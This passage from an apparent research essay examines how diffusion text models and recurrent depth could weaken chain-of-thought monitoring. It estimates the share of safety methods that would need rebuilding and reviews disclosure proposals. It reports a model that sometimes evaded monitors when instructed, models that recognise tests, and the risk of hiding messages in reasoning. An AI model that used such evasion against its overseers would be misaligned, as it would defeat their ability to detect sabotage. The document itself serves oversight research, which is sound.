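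Sheffield and colleagues recognise that depth misses some of the problem. They suspect that all text diffusion will produce less legible reasoning than autoregressive writing, because the reasoning develops across the whole text at once and its intermediate states are likely to look garbled. They consider limiting how much text a model may write per pass. A single sentence seems fine to them and 10,000 tokens seems concerning. DiffusionGemma's 256 tokens fall in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a written argument can explain how one step led to the next, while a readable intermediate state shows only a single moment, and that diffusion models may lose this explanation even at low depth.

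The two groups differ on interpretability. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading a network's internal state can fully replace readable reasoning, and expect the tools to work less well on larger models. The Google DeepMind result is evidence against the strongest version of this view, since a simple technique recovered most of DiffusionGemma's state. But the technique worked poorly on the model's intermediate layers, and a result from one model with 26 billion parameters can't show what would happen in a frontier model.

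Redwood's researchers also expect heavy reinforcement learning to widen the gap in legibility between diffusion and autoregressive models. DiffusionGemma is mild evidence against this, because it still scored about as well as Gemma 4 on monitoring after Google's reinforcement learning. That training also reduced the number of denoising steps, which reduced the depth available for hidden reasoning. Commercial pressure for speed may therefore limit hidden reasoning.

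A frontier developer would probably use far more reinforcement learning and might allow extra steps for hard problems, so the expectation is plausible but untested. A fair test would be to train a diffusion model and its autoregressive parent on the same tasks with the same rewards, and measure monitorability inside single canvases throughout training.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

Developers can also make reasoning harder to monitor in models that still write left to right. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that recurrent depth lets a model do more thinking before it writes anything, which can help a smaller, cheaper model perform better.

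An approximate formula from Sheffield and colleagues shows why looping matters more than ordinary growth. For a standard transformer,

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and S the length of the text, with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the width adds 240, less than 5%. Running all the layers twice adds 5,160.

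OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability declined from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, Astra, which is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, though it apparently couldn't disguise reasoning that it needed to write down. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that monitors with the full context, and not only those limited to the reasoning, also do worse at most output lengths.

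The UK AI Security Institute tested how much mathematics Astra can do without a chain of thought. Astra solved competition problems that take humans 30.9 minutes about half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. It also found Astra's written reasoning more compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning, but still generally understandable. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

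Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this comes from recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he did not deny using recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper and now an OpenAI researcher, attributes the decline to greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

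Pachocki's figure rules out Astra being deep enough to do nearly all its reasoning unseen. Astra could still be significantly deeper than OpenAI's more recent models, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is not Astra's immediate predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been only as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

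The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability alone can't explain the decline. Based on Astra's general progress, it estimates a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on the mathematics test, well below the observed 30.9. The estimate is a rough extrapolation, and familiarity with the test problems could account for part of the excess. The essay also points out that OpenAI's explanation would be the more worrying one if it were right, because every more capable model would then be harder to monitor, whatever its architecture.

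OpenAI could settle much of this by comparing otherwise similar models with different numbers of loops and measuring what each can solve without written reasoning. According to the essay, outsiders can't study how Astra performs without a chain of thought because OpenAI doesn't offer that mode to the public.

Depth alone poorly predicts monitorability in these two cases. DiffusionGemma may be 7.6 or even 28.6 times as deep as its parent model, yet their monitoring scores barely differ, while Astra's depth probably grew much less and its monitorability fell. The models differ too much in ability for a controlled comparison, but left-to-right writing doesn't guarantee that monitoring will keep working. A diffusion model's transparency is therefore best compared with that of autoregressive models from the same date, which may themselves have become harder to read.

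### Disclosing changes of architecture

Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If one laboratory gains from hidden reasoning, others may copy it and go further. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this as a coordination problem and calls what a developer gives up to stay monitorable the "monitorability tax". A developer that stayed autoregressive instead of adopting diffusion would give up little on busy servers and a lot when serving one user at a time.

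The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability can provide similar insight. The advice applies only "all else equal", so it gives little guidance to a developer whose less readable design is also cheaper or more capable.

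Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies for three things:

- **Depth reports.** Outside evaluators would verify the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. They wouldn't need to see the architecture. Interviews with staff, and a way for staff to report false statements, could be enough.
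- **Evidence about monitorability.** Companies would publish their test results, and independent experts would check them and run their own experiments about every six months.
- **A written policy.** Each company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

Covering prototypes is sensible because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it builds products around it. But one depth figure would not be enough for diffusion models. DiffusionGemma's depth is either close to its parent's or many times higher, depending on how one judges its self-conditioning numbers. A useful report would give both figures, along with the canvas size, the usual and maximum number of steps, and exactly what passes between steps.

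Other proposals rely on tests of the finished model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 ICML paper, asks developers to give third parties access to chains of thought and publish four indicators. Two describe how natural the reasoning is and how faithfully it reflects what the model does. The other two measure how well monitors detect problems and how much reading the reasoning helps them. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

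A comment in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that tests tend to overestimate safety, and that commitments should cover architecture as well as test results. DiffusionGemma supports the case for covering both, because the depth count shows that hidden reasoning is possible even though the monitoring tests show little sign of it so far.

According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the European Union's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper. The filings may not reach the researchers who would have to adapt their monitors to a new architecture. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the company did not say how it might define that limit.

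## Estimating how much safety work would be rebuilt

A laboratory that converted its flagship model to diffusion would have to rebuild about a third of its safety work, or nearly half if every method counted equally. One that used diffusion only for exact drafting would have to rebuild almost nothing. The estimate takes five steps:

1. List the main safety methods and what each assumes about the model.
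2. For each kind of diffusion, decide whether a method works unchanged, needs retraining or retuning, or needs a new design.
3. Count an unchanged method as 0, a retuned one as ½ and a redesigned one as 1, then take the average.
4. Take the average again, giving more weight to the methods that current safety arguments rely on most.
5. Multiply by the chance that such a model reaches the frontier.

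The ½ in the third step is a convention, since retuning can take anywhere from an afternoon to a year. The low end of each range below therefore includes only redesigned methods, and the high end also includes retuned methods, counted in full.

### Fifteen methods and their assumptions

In the table, "keep" means the procedure still works, but the lab has to rerun it on the new model. The weights add up to 100.

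| Method | What it assumes | Weight | Converted block diffusion | Token-only diffusion from scratch | Continuous diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on users' requests | finished text | 5 | keep | keep | keep |
| Filters on streaming replies | left-to-right text | 6 | retune | retune | retune |
| Behavioural tests of finished answers | finished outputs | 10 | keep | keep | keep |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | finished outputs | 15 | keep | keep | keep |
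| Monitoring of agents' actions | finished outputs | 12 | keep | keep | keep |
| Refusal training | left-to-right text | 8 | retune | retune | redesign |
| Reinforcement learning on safety rewards | exact likelihoods | 7 | redesign | redesign | redesign |
| Tests with fixed openings or resampling | left-to-right text | 3 | retune | retune | redesign |
| Likelihood-based tests | exact likelihoods | 1 | redesign | retune | redesign |
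| Chain-of-thought monitoring | readable reasoning | 20 | retune | retune | redesign |
| Capability tests without a chain of thought | readable reasoning | 4 | retune | retune | retune |
| Probes | transformer activations | 4 | retune | retune | retune |
| Sparse autoencoders | transformer activations | 2 | retune | retune | retune |
| Steering | transformer activations | 2 | retune | retune | retune |
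| Circuit tracing | transformer activations, left-to-right text | 1 | redesign | redesign | redesign |

Exact drafting has no column because it changes neither the main model nor the distribution of its text, so all fifteen methods keep working. The only likely nuisance is that a probe running in production would have to ignore activity from draft tokens the main model rejects.

The column for converted block diffusion describes a model like DiffusionGemma. It lists chain-of-thought monitoring as "retune", even though monitors did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on its parent. The model can erase a digit it has used, so a monitor should read the drafts too. In continuous diffusion, the drafts contain no definite text, so a monitor would need a new way to read them.

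Capability tests without a chain of thought need a subtler change. For an autoregressive model, the evaluator tells the model to answer immediately. DiffusionGemma can put its answer first and still use later positions on the canvas for reasoning, so the evaluator also has to restrict those positions and report the number of denoising steps.

### Where the weights come from

The weights are judgements, and the best evidence for them comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), which examines how people audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents. In a summary, Taylor calls chain-of-thought reasoning the most informative monitoring signal available. Watching only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, which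 works when harmful actions are easy to recognise as harmful. Developers have started to use simple probes in production, but more advanced tools for reading a network's internals aren't mature enough for most safety-critical work.

Chain-of-thought monitoring therefore gets the largest weight, 20, while the four tools that read a model's internals get 9 combined. OpenAI's practice supports this ordering. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by the blogger miclchen, OpenAI described a system in March 2026 that monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. A second model reads each agent's full record, including all its chains of thought, within 30 minutes after a session ends.

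Dangerous-capability evaluations get 15 because they support the simplest safety argument, which is that a model is unable to do serious harm. Refusal training and reinforcement learning on safety rewards get 15 between them. They shape how a model behaves, but a developer still needs other evidence that they worked.

### The share in each case

For converted block diffusion, three of the table's 15 methods need to be redesigned and eight need to be retuned, so the share by count is (3 + ½ × 8) / 15, or 47%. The redesigned methods have a combined weight of 9 and the retuned ones 49, so the weighted share is 9 + ½ × 49, or about 34%.

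| Case | Rebuilt share by count | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact drafting | 0% (0–7%) | 0% (0–4%) |
| Converted block diffusion | 47% (20–73%) | 34% (9–58%) |
| Token-only diffusion from scratch | 43% (13–73%) | 33% (8–58%) |
| Continuous diffusion | 57% (40–73%) | 49% (40–58%) |

Weighting lowers the share to be rebuilt in all three of the larger cases, because the four of fifteen methods that keep working carry 42% of the weight. Weighting also widens the gap between converted and continuous diffusion from 10 points to about 15, mostly because of chain-of-thought monitoring, which is the most important judgement in the table. The weighted share for converted block diffusion falls to about 24% if monitors need only the finished text, and rises to about 44% if the state between steps becomes unreadable.

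The rebuilt share depends even more on which safety argument a developer makes. If the argument relies entirely on dangerous-capability evaluations, nothing would need rebuilding in any of the four cases. But Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, expects such arguments to fail as models become more capable, and proposes one with two parts. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, then that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible. If each part gets half the weight, the rebuilt share is 50% for converted block diffusion and 75% for continuous diffusion. A switch in 2031 could therefore require more rebuilding than the same switch today, even if the methods didn't change.

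Some of this work would happen anyway. Interpretability researchers also have to train new autoencoders for each new autoregressive model, as Google did for Gemma 2 and again for Gemma 3. Leaving out probes, autoencoders and steering for this reason lowers the shares for converted block diffusion to 37% by count and about 30% by weight. Conversion could also preserve more than it does now. *Don't Retrain, Align* notes that existing methods don't explicitly preserve the parent's internal representations, and its own method adds that constraint. Nobody has tested whether the parent's safety tools still work after conversion with this method.

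### How long the rebuilding would take

So far, the recorded delay between a new kind of model and the first safety tool adapted to it has varied widely.

| Release | First adapted work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, June 2026 | Transparency study with monitoring tests | under a month |
| LLaDA, February 2025 | A2D refusal training, 2025 | at most 10 months |
| LLaDA, February 2025 | DLM-Scope autoencoders, February 2026 | 12 months |
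| LLaDA, February 2025 | Patching across denoising steps in a large model | still an open problem after 22 months |

The delay was short for DiffusionGemma because the researchers had privileged access. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* came from the company that built the model, and Brendan O'Donoghue worked on both the model and the study. Outside researchers can't start until a lab releases the weights, and they may never get the weights of a closed flagship model.

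The first version of a tool is also far from finished. In September 2026, 19 months after LLaDA, Wang and colleagues were still investigating how refusals form during denoising. A 12-month delay for autoencoders is not unusual either. Google released its tools for Gemma 3 in December 2025, nine months after the first Gemma 3 models, even though those models used a familiar architecture.

Computation is a small obstacle to training a first set of autoencoders but a large obstacle to training a thorough set. For DLM-Scope, Wang and colleagues trained 36 autoencoders on LLaDA with six H100 processors. Running LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, over 150 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even if they repeated that run for each autoencoder, the total would be about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.1% of the computation used to train LLaDA.

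For Gemma Scope, a much more complete set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computation as for training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and stored about 20 pebibytes of network activity. Its successor for Gemma 3 required storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

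Diffusion could multiply the computation needed. Training a separate set of that kind for each of 12 denoising steps would take 1.8 times as much computation as training the model itself. DLM-Scope avoided this by training one autoencoder on a mix of all noise levels.

Tools that trace causes across layers are harder still to rebuild. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) explains that their computation grows with the square of the number of layers, because every layer can affect every later one, though efficient software makes the growth roughly linear. Treating 12 denoising steps as one network 12 times as deep would therefore multiply the computation by 144, or by about 12 with efficient software.

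From these delays and costs, a well-funded laboratory with access to its own model might need:

- **1 to 4 weeks** to run the unchanged tests again
- **2 to 6 months** to retune filters, refusal training and chain-of-thought monitors
- **3 to 9 months** to retrain probes, autoencoders and steering
- **1 to 3 years** for the hardest new designs, which are circuit tracing across steps and monitoring of continuous states.

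Unlike the other methods that need redesigning, reinforcement learning is one that safety researchers probably wouldn't have to redesign themselves. A laboratory needs it to make the model capable, so safety researchers would probably inherit a working method, as they did with DiffusionGemma.

AI assistance should shorten the retraining more than the work on new designs. Suppose a ten-month project has six months of programming and analysis and four months of waiting for processors, arranging access and checking results. If AI makes the programming and analysis three times as fast, the project takes six months. If AI makes them ten times as fast, the project still takes 4.6 months.

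Checking the tools is the harder problem for new designs. Researchers need to test a tool meant to reveal hidden reasoning on models whose hidden reasoning they already know, and someone has to build those models first. AI would also help laboratories convert their flagship models sooner, so building tools faster doesn't guarantee a shorter period without good ones. If the AI assistants helping to build the tools are themselves models whose oversight is in doubt, people will have to check the tools especially carefully.

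### The expected figure

If a diffusion model reaches the frontier, it will most likely be a converted one, because conversion is cheap and every laboratory already has a suitable parent model. Reasonable odds are 75% for converted block diffusion, 10% for token-only diffusion from scratch and 15% for continuous diffusion. Averaging the weighted shares with these odds gives

0.75 × 34% + 0.10 × 33% + 0.15 × 49% ≈ 36%

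There is an estimated 11% chance that one of the five best models will generate text by diffusion by the end of 2031. Its developer would then have to rebuild about 36% of its safety work, so the expected share is 0.11 × 36%, or about 4%. The low ends of the ranges for adoption and rebuilding give about 0.5%, and the high ends give about 10%. Weighting every method equally raises the central estimate only to 5%, so uncertainty about adoption affects the result far more than the choice of weights.

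A fast product tier is much more likely, at 65%, which would put the expected share of safety work to be rebuilt at about 23%. That figure overstates the work needed, because safety arguments for a small, fast model can rely more on dangerous-capability evaluations, which need no rebuilding.

### Why the average misleads

There is an 89% chance that no frontier developer will need to rebuild any safety work because of diffusion by the end of 2031, and an 11% chance that at least one will have to rebuild about a third of it, possibly in a hurry. The 4% estimate is an average over these two outcomes, not an amount that any developer will actually rebuild.

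The danger also grows faster than the share of safety work that needs rebuilding. Suppose a laboratory uses three independent checks on its agents. Action monitoring misses 30% of sabotage attempts, chain-of-thought monitoring misses 20%, and a probe misses 50%. Together they miss 3% (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5). Without chain-of-thought monitoring they miss 15%, and without the probe as well, 30%, so losing two of the three checks makes undetected sabotage ten times as common. In practice, the checks' mistakes overlap, so these multiples won't hold exactly. Taylor therefore wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods tend to fail together.

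A change of architecture can weaken several safety methods at once. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some oversight could disappear unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties it depends on. A probe that no longer works on a diffusion model's half-finished text still produces a score, which might look reassuring.

The damage could spread to autoregressive models as well, because developers often train one model on text written by another. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model with little capacity for hidden reasoning could inherit dangerous skills from one with a lot of it, such as hiding messages inside an ordinary-looking chain of thought. A single continuous diffusion model used to produce training data could therefore affect models that don't use diffusion.

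### Oversight is weakening without diffusion

Diffusion is only one of many threats to current methods. Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and conclude that its present foundations will probably erode unless developers intervene. Three of them bear directly on the table:

- Models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, which undermines the behavioural tests that diffusion leaves intact.
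- Future systems may store memories as numbers instead of text, or keep updating their weights after release.
- New architectures may let models do long reasoning internally, through diffusion or by other means.

The experts disagreed about whether architectures of the third kind will take over, so their interviews don't justify raising the 11%. The interviews do suggest that the "keep" entries are too optimistic as a forecast. Behavioural tests and dangerous-capability evaluations account for 25 of the 100 points. If developers had to retune both because models recognise tests, the weighted share for converted block diffusion would rise from 34% to 46%, but diffusion would not be the cause.

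Taylor, speaking personally, calls today's oversight "Not great, not terrible" and says overseers can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave. The concern is that current models may be unusually easy to oversee, so preparing for diffusion is worth more if it also helps with these other threats.

### Preparing now or waiting

There are good reasons to wait before rebuilding safety work for diffusion models. They probably won't reach the frontier by 2031. If they do, tools built today may not work on the design that gets there, just as refusal methods for masked models already can't be applied directly to DiffusionGemma. Better AI assistants should also make the same work easier in two years. Working on diffusion until then would take researchers' time away from the models people use now, some of which are already getting harder to monitor.

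But waiting would prolong the period without adequate tools, just when they matter most. Suppose five researcher-years of preparation would cut that period from twelve months to four. With an 11% chance of needing the tools, the expected reduction is 0.11 × 8, or about 0.9 months. Preparation is then worthwhile if avoiding one month without the tools is worth at least 5.7 researcher-years. If the work has only an even chance of fitting the design laboratories adopt, the threshold doubles to about 11. A laboratory running thousands of powerful agents might well consider avoiding such a month worth either amount, though these inputs are illustrative and the real reduction could be much smaller.

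Early evidence can also influence whether a developer adopts a design, since it can still drop a prototype or choose a token-only version. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might give up a change that slightly improves capability but makes the chain of thought much less legible. However, diffusion's speed could be worth far more than a slight improvement.

The sensible compromise is to do the cheap work now, especially where it would still be useful if laboratories chose another architecture:

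- **Test whether existing tools survive conversion.** Gemma Scope already provides autoencoders for Gemma 2, one of the models that Kuiper and Bagheri converted. Running those autoencoders on the converted model at several noise levels would give a first answer for very little money, though such a light conversion may preserve more than a thorough one.
- **Build monitoring tests that include real misbehaviour inside a single canvas.** The DiffusionGemma study had no such cases. Redwood Research outlines a suitable design, in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one and monitors try to catch it. Evaluators first just ask the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. None of this depends on the order in which the model writes.
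- **Keep the drafts.** Saving eight candidate tokens and their probabilities for every position and step takes about 150 kilobytes per canvas at six bytes per candidate. A service that writes a billion tokens a day would need less than 600 gigabytes a day, which is cheap compared with generating the text.

Complete sets of autoencoders for diffusion models, and tools made only for continuous diffusion, can wait for a clearer sign of frontier adoption. If a leading developer documented a diffusion version of its flagship with nearly the same scores, the chance of frontier adoption would rise to about 33%, and the expected share of safety work to be rebuilt would rise to 12%. Preparation would then be worth about three times as much per researcher, and researchers would know which design to prepare for. However, a laboratory that is already developing such a model in secret has that information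 today, and should start rebuilding its monitors before it decides on a release date.
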